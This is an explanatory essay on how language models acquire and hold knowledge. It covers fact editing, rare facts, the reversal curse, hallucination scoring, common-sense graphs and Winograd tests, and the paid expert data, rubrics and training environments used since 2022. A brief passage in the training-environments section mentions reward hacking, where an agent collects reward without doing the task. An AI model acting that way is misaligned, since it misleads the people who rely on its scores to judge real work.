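About two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued that these layers work as memories. Each layer contains thousands of pairs of number lists, called keys and values. The key responds to a pattern in the text so far, and the value raises the scores of certain next tokens. Graduate students looked at the passages that activated 160 keys most strongly and found a recognisable pattern for every key, including one that responded to passages about television shows.

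However, hundreds of pairs were active at once in each layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single pair. A network therefore usually combines many pairs to make a prediction, whereas an expert system could reach a conclusion with a single rule.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced individual facts in GPT-2. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model predicts "Seattle". They scrambled the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made the right answer much less likely. Then they restored the original internal values one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, the middle feed-forward layers mattered most while the network was processing the last token of the name.

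They then edited one of those layers. The layer multiplies a key *k* by a table of parameters *W* to get a value. To make the Space Needle's key, *k*\*, produce a value *v*\* that leads to "Paris", the simplest correction is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*k*\*),

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, while any key at right angles to *k*\* gives the same value as before. (The actual method also adjusts for keys that tend to overlap.) On a standard test of 10,000 facts, 99.8 per cent of the edits produced the new answer.

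This does not show that GPT-2 had stored the fact in that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not rule out that another layer would have worked as well or better, and reports that tracing poorly predicted the best layer to edit. The tracing result itself seems fairly robust, since *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found much the same location in networks that can fill in missing words in any order.

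### Rare facts

In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a network with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 per cent of questions right when there were ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that repetition also helps a network to reproduce text word for word.

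Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted more carefully by labelling the people, places and other things mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They then trained networks of up to a billion parameters on that text. On questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, the networks got up to 66 per cent right. Overall they got only 7.4 per cent, because most questions were about obscure things. Larger networks did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. The networks also forgot some facts during training, including a few that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

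Much larger networks learn rarer facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest questions were about well-known facts. Some of the hardest required the model to name a little-cited computer scientist's research field and one of their papers, colleagues or employers. Among models of known size, those with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher.

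Newer models of the same size did no better. Li estimated a gain of 0.13 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score has halved about every three and a half months. If facts followed that trend, Li's scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. He argues that better training can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact, such as the year a museum was founded. This resembles Lenat and Feigenbaum's distinction between methods of reasoning and specific knowledge, and suggests that specific knowledge still takes resources to acquire, though companies now add parameters instead of conducting interviews.

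### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described another failure, which they called the reversal curse. They trained networks on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The networks could then name Hawthorne's composition, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. Asked about real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

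The likely cause is that predicting the next token teaches a network what follows "Uriah Hawthorne" without requiring it to learn what follows the title. Editing has the same limitation, since Meng and colleagues' method changes a fact in only one direction. A logic-based system such as Cyc would store one relation and could query it from either end.

Networks can reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so their failure to reverse facts learned in training comes from how they store those facts, not from an inability to reason about them. The failure matters less for famous facts, which people write in both orders. Researchers at Meta reduced it in 2024 by also training on text with the word order reversed. In 2025 LLaDA, a network that fills in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem. Both approaches change the training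 data or the objective, and ordinary next-token training still seems to have this weakness.

### Confident errors

A network that lacks a fact often produces a plausible but false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain separately how hallucinations start and why they persist.

Some errors start in pretraining because some facts follow no pattern. If a network has never seen somebody's birthday, it cannot work it out. Turing and Good showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai's group used this result to estimate how common such gaps are. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained network should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the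 network always answers and that its probabilities match how often things are true.

They argue that it persists because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average. They would deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, and a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.75.

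OpenAI reported that, on a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy, but with one point off for each wrong answer it scores −51 and the newer one −4. Scoring by accuracy alone can therefore favour the less reliable model. This does not prove that scoring causes most hallucinations, and a model also has to be able to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

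In Li's results, the ranking of 2026 models still depends heavily on how errors are scored. Li deducts nothing for errors. Averaged over the tiers, GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 per cent of his questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 73.5 per cent, Opus 4.7 67.6 per cent and Opus 4.8 only 61.9 per cent. Li attributes the drop across Opus versions mostly to the later ones declining to answer more often, and even a mild penalty for errors largely restores the expected order. In the most obscure tier, the strongest models got only 22 to 28 per cent right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Letting models reason before answering added 2.3 points on average but did not help in that tier, as one would expect if the models did not contain the facts.

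### Correcting what a network has learned

XCON was expensive to maintain, but Digital's engineers could find the rule that was wrong. A network's knowledge isn't written as rules that engineers can read. Roberts and colleagues noted that training doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a particular fact, and offers no direct way to remove one. Methods for inspecting networks have improved since then. In 2025, Anthropic traced how one of its models got from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. But its researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

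Editing individual facts looked like a substitute for rewriting rules, but it has worked poorly in more realistic tests. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues asked edited networks ordinary questions and let them answer freely. The edits worked 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent in the usual tests. Changing one fact can also require changing related facts, as when a new prime minister means a new prime minister's spouse. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists several tests for such consequences, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists "superficial editing" as an open problem, meaning that the answer changes but the network cannot reason from it.

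Making many edits to a network can also cause damage that ordinary tests miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing* (2026), a network scored the same on a broad set of exam questions after 1,000 edits as before. But its error in judging which answers to rely on was twenty times that of a network with random changes of the same size.

### Looking things up

Retrieval avoids most of this by leaving the facts outside the network. A program searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the network answers from them. Someone can update a fact by editing a document, and a reader can check the source. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search correctly answered 90 per cent of the questions in its short factual test, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

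*NanoKnow* (2026) tested networks whose training text is public and found that providing a relevant passage greatly improved accuracy at every size. The relative gain was largest for small networks and shrank as networks grew and retained more from training.

The search can still return a wrong or outdated page, and the network may not follow a correct one. Gottesman and colleagues put false statements in their network's prompt, such as that the capital of France was Rome, and then asked about the same facts. The network was less likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the original answer had often appeared together in training. This helps when the prompt is wrong but does harm when the fact has changed since training. A network also needs much knowledge to understand the passage, as Lenat and Feigenbaum said of their reading machine. Pretraining supplies that knowledge, so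 retrieval adds to what the parameters hold but does not replace it.

### Learning after training

Retrieval leaves the network unchanged. Continual learning would let it keep acquiring knowledge without losing what it had. The main obstacle is that the same parameters hold many facts, so changing them for one fact disturbs others. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill.

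Language models have this problem too. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learned new facts slowly in further training and, as it learned them, made more mistakes about facts it already knew. Limiting which parts of the model change can reduce the loss. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley taught a model new trivia facts, and its performance on an older set of questions fell by 89 per cent. When they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts, it learned as much and its performance on the older questions fell by only 11 per cent. The experiment was small, though, and repeated losses of that size would be too much for a system that had to learn every day for years.

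The editing results from 2026 suggest that nobody can yet make thousands of separate changes safely. In practice, companies retrain their models or release new ones, and let a model keep notes in files it can read later. These notes are easy to inspect and correct, like entries in a knowledge base. But the model has to find the right note each time, and a skill that nobody can put into words is as hard to record in a file as it was in a rule.

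## Common sense: written-out knowledge against trained models

The everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted for Cyc seemed the hardest kind for a machine to learn from text, because people rarely write it down. *Automating Common Sense* describes common sense as what every schoolchild knows about the world, plus ways of drawing obvious conclusions from it. To understand Lenat and Feigenbaum's sentence "The box is in the pen", a reader must know that a box is too big to fit in a writing pen, which no author would bother to mention. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used almost the same sentence to argue that a machine could not translate well without a universal encyclopedia, and he thought it absurd to expect one.

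Text can also give a false picture of everyday life. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme counted mentions of various actions in web text and found far more mentions of murder than of exhaling. A program that used such counts to estimate how often things happen might rate murder as more common than exhaling.

### Volunteers and paid workers

Cyc needed coders trained in logic. In 1999 Push Singh and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab turned to the public with Open Mind Common Sense, a website where volunteers typed in everyday facts in ordinary English. By 2004 about 14,000 people had contributed some 700,000 sentences.

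ConceptNet, which grew out of that project, turns such sentences into links between words or phrases, such as "net, used for, catching fish". By 2017 it had about 21 million links, but most came from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, and recorded things like translations and word forms. A link is also much simpler than a rule in Cyc because it can't include conditions or exceptions. This makes links easy for volunteers to write but limits what a program can infer from them.

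ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published in 2019, covers the causes and effects of everyday events. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk wrote about 877,000 entries for 24,000 events. In one entry, if X compliments Y, Y will probably return the compliment. A later version had 1.33 million entries and more kinds of relation, including what might prevent an event. For example, X cannot attack Y if someone is restraining X.

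A graph like this is no help with an event that nobody has entered. In 2019 Antoine Bosselut and colleagues built COMET to fill such gaps. They trained OpenAI's first GPT model further on entries from a graph, so that it learned to predict the end of an entry from the event and the relation. It could then complete entries for new events. Judges accepted up to 77.5 per cent of its first-choice completions in the style of ATOMIC and 91.7 per cent of those in the style of ConceptNet. The same network did worse on ATOMIC without GPT's pretraining, so GPT must already have picked up some useful knowledge from books, which were not written to teach common sense.

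### The Winograd schema

Researchers needed a test that a program could pass only if it had common sense. Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The word "they" refers to the councilmen, but it would refer to the demonstrators if "feared" were replaced with "advocated". In 1995, Lenat used a version with police and demonstrators to argue for Cyc.

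Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and in 2012 he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published the full case for it. Their best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small" and the same sentence with "large". The program sees one of the two, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the suitcase in the first sentence and the trophy in the second. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both, so it is right half the time. Levesque and his co-authors excluded pairs that a program could solve from word associations, such as one about whether a racing car or a school bus was going fast. People find the questions easy and anyone can mark the answers, so the three researchers thought this a better test than Turing's, in which a machine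 tries to pass as human in conversation.

The schemas were slow to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Both versions of a schema had to sound natural while differing by only a word or two, and many promising sentences had no usable partner.

In the only formal contest, held in 2016, six programs attempted 60 similar pronoun problems, taken mainly from books. The best got 58 per cent right. Most of the others contained hand-written knowledge for the examples already published, and did no better than chance on new ones. A program that Arpit Sharma described in 2019 depended on people to prepare each problem. It solved 84.2 per cent of a set of schemas when he analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half with an automatic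 parser.

The next table gives scores on the standard set of 273 sentences. On about half of them, people scored 92 per cent.

| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules with web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Small language models | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained further on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% |
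| GPT-3, without further training | 2020 | 88.3% |

In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute created WinoGrande to make the test larger and harder. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then used a program to remove those that simple classifiers could usually solve from statistical clues, which left 12,282. People scored 94 per cent, while RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, scored 79.1. A version of Google's T5 scored above 91 per cent within about two years.

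Many of WinoGrande's sentences were poor. In one, square tablecloths could not cover round tables because the tablecloths were square, which gives the answer away. The filter had also removed one sentence from many pairs, leaving more than half of the remaining questions unpaired. A program could therefore benefit from clues that the original paired design would have cancelled out.

### Did the programs have common sense?

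Kocijan and colleagues argue that they probably did not, although the group includes two of the test's creators and the builder of the system that scored 72.5 per cent. They point out that a model might use the fact that large things don't fit into small ones to interpret a pronoun, yet fail to use it when planning how to pack a suitcase. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice. The test's creators had assumed that a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to solve these problems, which Kocijan and colleagues now consider a mistake. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the contest would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without understanding.

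Flaws in the test explain only part of the scores. Annotators found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by association, such as one about whether a fallen tree or a damaged roof needed repairing. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent, far below 90. The schemas had also been on the web for years, and OpenAI found 132 of them in GPT-3's training text, but GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the sentences that did not overlap with that text. Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that stricter scoring and other corrections lowered the results considerably, though they studied models trained specifically for the task, not models like GPT-3.

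The scores are good evidence that large models can use everyday knowledge when they read, but much weaker evidence that they can use it reliably elsewhere. Lenat's argument was about reading, and he was wrong to say that a machine could not resolve such pronouns until people had written down what it needed to know.

### Models that write the knowledge base

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, reversed the usual order by having a language model write a graph like ATOMIC. They gave GPT-3 ten sample events at a time and had it continue the list. This produced 165,000 events, compared with 6,200 in the part of ATOMIC they used. GPT-3 then filled in seven relations for each event, such as what person X needed beforehand or how X would feel afterwards. Another relation covers what could prevent the event. For example, X sings a song unless X can't remember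 the lyrics.

The researchers paid people to judge samples from both graphs. They also trained a second program, the critic, on 10,000 human judgements to filter out bad entries. In one bad entry, X could not find his shirt and was therefore wearing a shirt.

| Graph | Entries | Judged acceptable | Acceptable entries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC, written by people | 0.61 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
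| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

The machine-written graph cost about $6,000, while West and colleagues estimated that the human-written one cost $40,000 or more. They trained a small model on each graph, much as Bosselut's group had trained COMET. Judges accepted 87.5 per cent of the completions from the model trained on the filtered machine-written graph, 81.5 per cent from the one trained on the human-written graph, and 73.3 per cent from GPT-3 itself.

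The judges spent about half a minute on each task, so "acceptable" means little more than plausible. A larger graph also isn't always more useful. *CAR* (2023) reports that question-answering models trained only on the machine-written graph did no better than models trained on ATOMIC. Still, people had judged 10,000 entries instead of writing 600,000. According to West and colleagues, ordinary text does not contain this kind of knowledge in a form that a program could extract directly. GPT-3 could produce it because everyday knowledge affects what people write even when they don't state it. For example, many authors describe singers who forget the lyrics and stop, though few explain that singers need to remember them.

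Language models can also write knowledge bases for expert systems. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start with one topic and ask a model for related concepts and the links between them, then ask the same about each new concept. If every answer adds five new concepts, three rounds produce 155 concepts (5 + 25 + 125). A program turns the answers into Prolog, a language for logical rules, and an expert can correct the file before anyone uses it. The researchers checked 250 facts and found 99.2 per cent of them correct, though by their statistical bound the true rate could be as low as 90.6 per cent.

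This greatly reduces the work of knowledge engineering, but only for the easier part. A great deal has been published about one of their examples, the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, but no textbook contained PUFF's 55 rules, and a model can't reproduce knowledge that nobody has written down or implied. Models may also be unreliable at writing exact logical structure. In Coppola's experiments, a language model was right 95 per cent of the time about which word a phrase such as "with a telescope" belonged to. When it had to work out the structure of whole sentences, it linked only 12.4 per cent of words correctly, so Coppola uses a grammar for the last step.

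### Lenat and Marcus's case for explicit knowledge

Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, published a month before Lenat died, that language models still needed a partner like Cyc. ChatGPT had given them contradictory answers, first that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet* and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also answered incorrectly when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. They thought such facts were missing from the web because everyone takes them for granted.

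Cyc can work out commonsense conclusions from general rules and show each step. For example, if a woman sees her daughter take her first step, Cyc can conclude that the mother is probably smiling. It has rules that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that an achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. It can also list the source of every rule it used. One rule can replace millions of separately recorded facts. For example, 10,000 kinds of living thing form about 50 million pairs, such as moose and mouse. Cyc's coders linked Cyc to the biological classification and added a rule that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other, so they didn't have to record that each pair is different.

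A conclusion that people can check may still be wrong, because most of Cyc's rules have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold only 37 per cent of the time. Cyc looks for arguments on both sides and usually prefers the more specific, which should catch some of these errors. Lenat also reported that Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle tackle any problem, had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. His team had switched it off about ten years earlier.

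They proposed several ways to combine the two kinds of system. Cyc could check a model's answers or generate billions of true statements for its training, and the model could draft new entries for Cyc. When they had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a particular date into Cyc's language, the result looked impressive but had the date touching the object. They hoped Cyc could correct such drafts more easily than it could translate English by itself.

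In a project on genetic data, Cyc searched for causal explanations of statistical links between mutations and diseases. One explanation connected a mutation to early osteoporosis in ten steps. It also predicted that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. This is a good argument for explicit reasoning in medicine, where a doctor may need to know why a program reached its answer.

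There have been few direct replies to Lenat and Marcus. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts their complaints about language models but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and suggests that its closed nature may be why its approach never spread. West and colleagues' results also count against the claim that models can't learn what people leave unsaid, since GPT-3 produced millions of acceptable everyday facts. But neither reply removes the need for checking. Judges rejected nearly a fifth of GPT-3's unfiltered statements, which had the same form as the acceptable ones.

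### Can text teach physical common sense?

Some researchers doubt that a machine can learn how objects behave from text. Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, and the child also handles objects.

Two studies from 2025 support a moderate version of this view. Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models' ratings were close to people's for qualities such as how emotional a word is, less close for the senses it involves, and least close for the parts of the body it involves. Models also trained on images matched people better on vision. At Meta, Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested whether programs could distinguish possible events from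 impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of ordinary videos, got 98 per cent right on one test, while language models that accept video were close to chance. However, those language models may contain the knowledge that objects don't vanish but fail to detect what happens in a video.

Other results suggest that models can learn a good deal about the physical world from text. PIQA, a 2019 test by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, asks questions such as how to separate an egg yolk with a plastic bottle (squeeze the bottle, hold it against the yolk and let go). People scored 95 per cent and the best model of the time scored 77. In October 2025, 335 researchers published Global PIQA, which covers 116 languages and dialects. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages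 with less text. This gap could mean that models learn physical facts mainly from text, though more than half of the questions in the main set involved local foods or customs. Also in 2025, Junlin Han and colleagues found that training on text alone gave models abilities they could later use to reason about pictures, and that code and mathematics helped most.

Even when a model has the relevant knowledge, it may not use it. In February 2026 the software company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Most recommended walking, although the car has to be there. A few of the strongest models answered correctly in all ten attempts, and about three in ten of the people surveyed got it wrong.

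Text can teach some physical common sense, but it probably teaches less about seeing and moving than about most other things. We can't tell how much less by testing the leading models, because companies now train them on pictures and video as well. Relying on video would not bring back the old bottleneck, since people record it for their own purposes and a network can learn from it without labels.

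### What curated graphs are still for

Hand-built graphs of common sense have become less important as a source of knowledge for language programs. West and colleagues list earlier uses of them in chatbots, story-telling and sarcasm. Researchers also use the graphs to write tests. In 2019 Alon Talmor and colleagues had workers write 12,247 multiple-choice questions from links in ConceptNet. The resulting test, CommonsenseQA, became a standard one for language models.

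Curated graphs remain more useful where an organisation needs a fixed vocabulary or entries it can correct. Hospitals use SNOMED CT, a medical terminology maintained by specialists, so different record systems code the same diagnosis the same way. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, which took over much of Freebase's data and gives each person, place or other thing its own identifier.

Amazon's online store uses a common-sense graph called COSMO, which the company described in 2024. Language models suggest why customers buy particular products, and people judge a sample of the suggestions. Amazon produced millions of entries from about 30,000 annotated examples. The graph can connect a search for shoes for pregnant women with slip-resistant shoes, even if the product descriptions never mention pregnancy.

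## Paid experts and written instructions: what people still supply by hand, 2022 to 2026

Pretraining gave language models much of the knowledge people had written down, but it did not teach them to do what a user asks. If someone told GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a child, it might reply with more requests like that one, because web pages often contain lists of similar requests. To correct this, AI companies went back to paying people to supply knowledge by hand.

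### Demonstrations and ratings

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, is the best-known early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped to train it. They first wrote good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining.

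Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is 50 per cent for equal scores and 88 per cent for a difference of 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

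Finally, InstructGPT answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of human judges, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large. InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although its training data contained few of either. A little hand-made data therefore affected much more than the tasks it covered, probably because GPT-3 already had the relevant knowledge and mainly needed to learn when to use it. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues supported this view with LIMA, a model they trained further on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. It did about as well as models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary ones.

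However, the quality of a rating depends on what the rater knows. A contractor without medical training can tell which of two diagnoses is clearer but not which is right. As models improved, companies needed people who could answer questions the models got wrong.

### Rubrics

Paid experts can write rubrics, which break the judgement of a long answer into yes-or-no questions. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance by 182 professionals, with 19,356 criteria. For each task, an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. Essential criteria have a weight of 8 or more, and criteria that describe faults have a negative weight. For example, one criterion penalises an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question.

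Suppose a rubric has three desirable points worth 10, 6 and 4, and a fault worth −8. An answer that makes the first and third points but commits the fault scores 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 out of 20, or 0.3. On the full set of tasks, the best models of November 2025 averaged 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law.

A language model usually marks answers against the rubrics. In a check on 101 tasks, GPT-4.1's marks agreed with experts' about as often as the experts' marks agreed with each other, though agreement among the experts was only moderate. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, scores medical conversations in the same way, using 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. Companies can use rubrics to test a model or to set the reward in training.

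Writing rubrics takes a lot of time. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, including the time to invent the task and mark three models' answers. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4 per cent of the criteria.

### Training environments

Experts also help build training environments for agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps by using software. Each environment is a simulated workplace that contains a task, the tools for doing it and a program that scores the result. An agent can attempt the task thousands of times without anyone watching.

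*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data supplier, involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, builders have to reproduce almost every step a customer might take. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* describes AI developers paying startups for copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel.

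A carelessly designed score can teach an agent the wrong thing. Ross Taylor, formerly of Meta, has warned about reward hacking, in which an agent gets the reward without doing the task, according to Dataconomy. One of EURISKO's heuristics did much the same by getting credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

### The size of the trade

Press reports of the AI companies' budgets are mostly second-hand. Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments* relays a September 2025 report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, and $8 billion by 2030.

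The suppliers' revenues are somewhat better evidence. The figures in the next table come from Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* and Inc. Russia. They are annualised, meaning they project a recent period's revenue over a whole year.

| Supplier | From | To | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $1 billion | $2 billion | Four months to July 2026 |
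| Snorkel AI | About $20 million | Over $350 million | Year to September 2026 |
| Micro1 | $100 million | $500 million | Eight months to August 2026 |

Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a financial document summarised by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. About 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. Surge AI, a rival, reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

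Much of this money goes to the experts. Outlook Business reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. At an assumed $90 an hour, that buys about 44,000 hours of work a day. At that rate, Mercor's contractors would take about three months to match the 2,000 person-years that went into Cyc. Most contractors probably earn less than $90 an hour, so the same spending would get there sooner.

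### Rules in plain language

People also write instructions that an agent reads while it works, without further training. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and worked examples. An AGENTS.md file contains instructions for working on a particular software project, such as how to run its tests. These instructions resemble the rules of an expert system but are written in ordinary language. For example, one skill for updating office records includes a rule against changing any field that the task does not mention.

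*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved. GLM 5.1 with skills succeeded on 58.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 51.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 without them. But the average gain probably overstates what a typical skill would achieve, because the researchers had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

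The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering, and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers programming far better than topics such as scientific signal processing.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that AGENTS.md files made little difference to the success rate on 138 programming tasks. Files written by the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4 points, and files written by language models lowered it by about 2 points. Either change could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of file raised costs by roughly 20 per cent or more, because agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring. The test measured only whether the code worked, so it could have missed other benefits, such as code that follows the project's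 conventions.

The two results are compatible. An agent can find out how a software project is organised by reading the code, so an overview adds little, but it cannot find out a laboratory's working methods that way. Instructions seem to help most when they contain information the model lacks and cannot easily look up.

Plain-language rules can also interfere with each other, as XCON's did. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites another test in which skills helped little and sometimes did harm by conflicting with the project. In SkillsBench, sets of up to three modules worked better than larger sets.

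### What an hour of expert time buys

Writing one item has not become dramatically quicker since the 1980s. ProfBench has about 31 criteria per task, and each criterion took 20 to 40 minutes, including the expert's other work on the task.

| Item | Labour | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| R1 rule, 1979 | About 2.7 hours | Handles one situation in configuring a computer |
| Common-sense entry, Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 estimate | 24 minutes | Records one piece of everyday knowledge |
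| ProfBench criterion, 2025 | 20 to 40 minutes | Checks one point in any answer to one task |
| BC Protocol example, 2026 | 6 to 12 minutes | Shows how an expert reasoned about one decision |

The last row comes from *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026), which revived the knowledge-engineering interview to produce training data. An expert talks through a decision while a partner who knows less about the subject asks about the steps the expert has skipped. An hour of conversation produces 10 to 20 examples. Counting both speakers' time, each example takes 6 to 12 minutes of labour, excluding any editing of the transcript. Zou and Xu argue that earlier interviewers had to turn what they heard into IF-THEN rules, whereas a language model can learn directly from the explanation.

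Zou and Xu's argument is convincing, but their experiment is weak. They compared 20 explanations from conversations with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three language models rated the conversational ones far more natural (4.80 against 1.30), but rated the written ones higher for information density. Zou and Xu were the two speakers, the subject was fiction, and the ratings do not show which set would train a better model.

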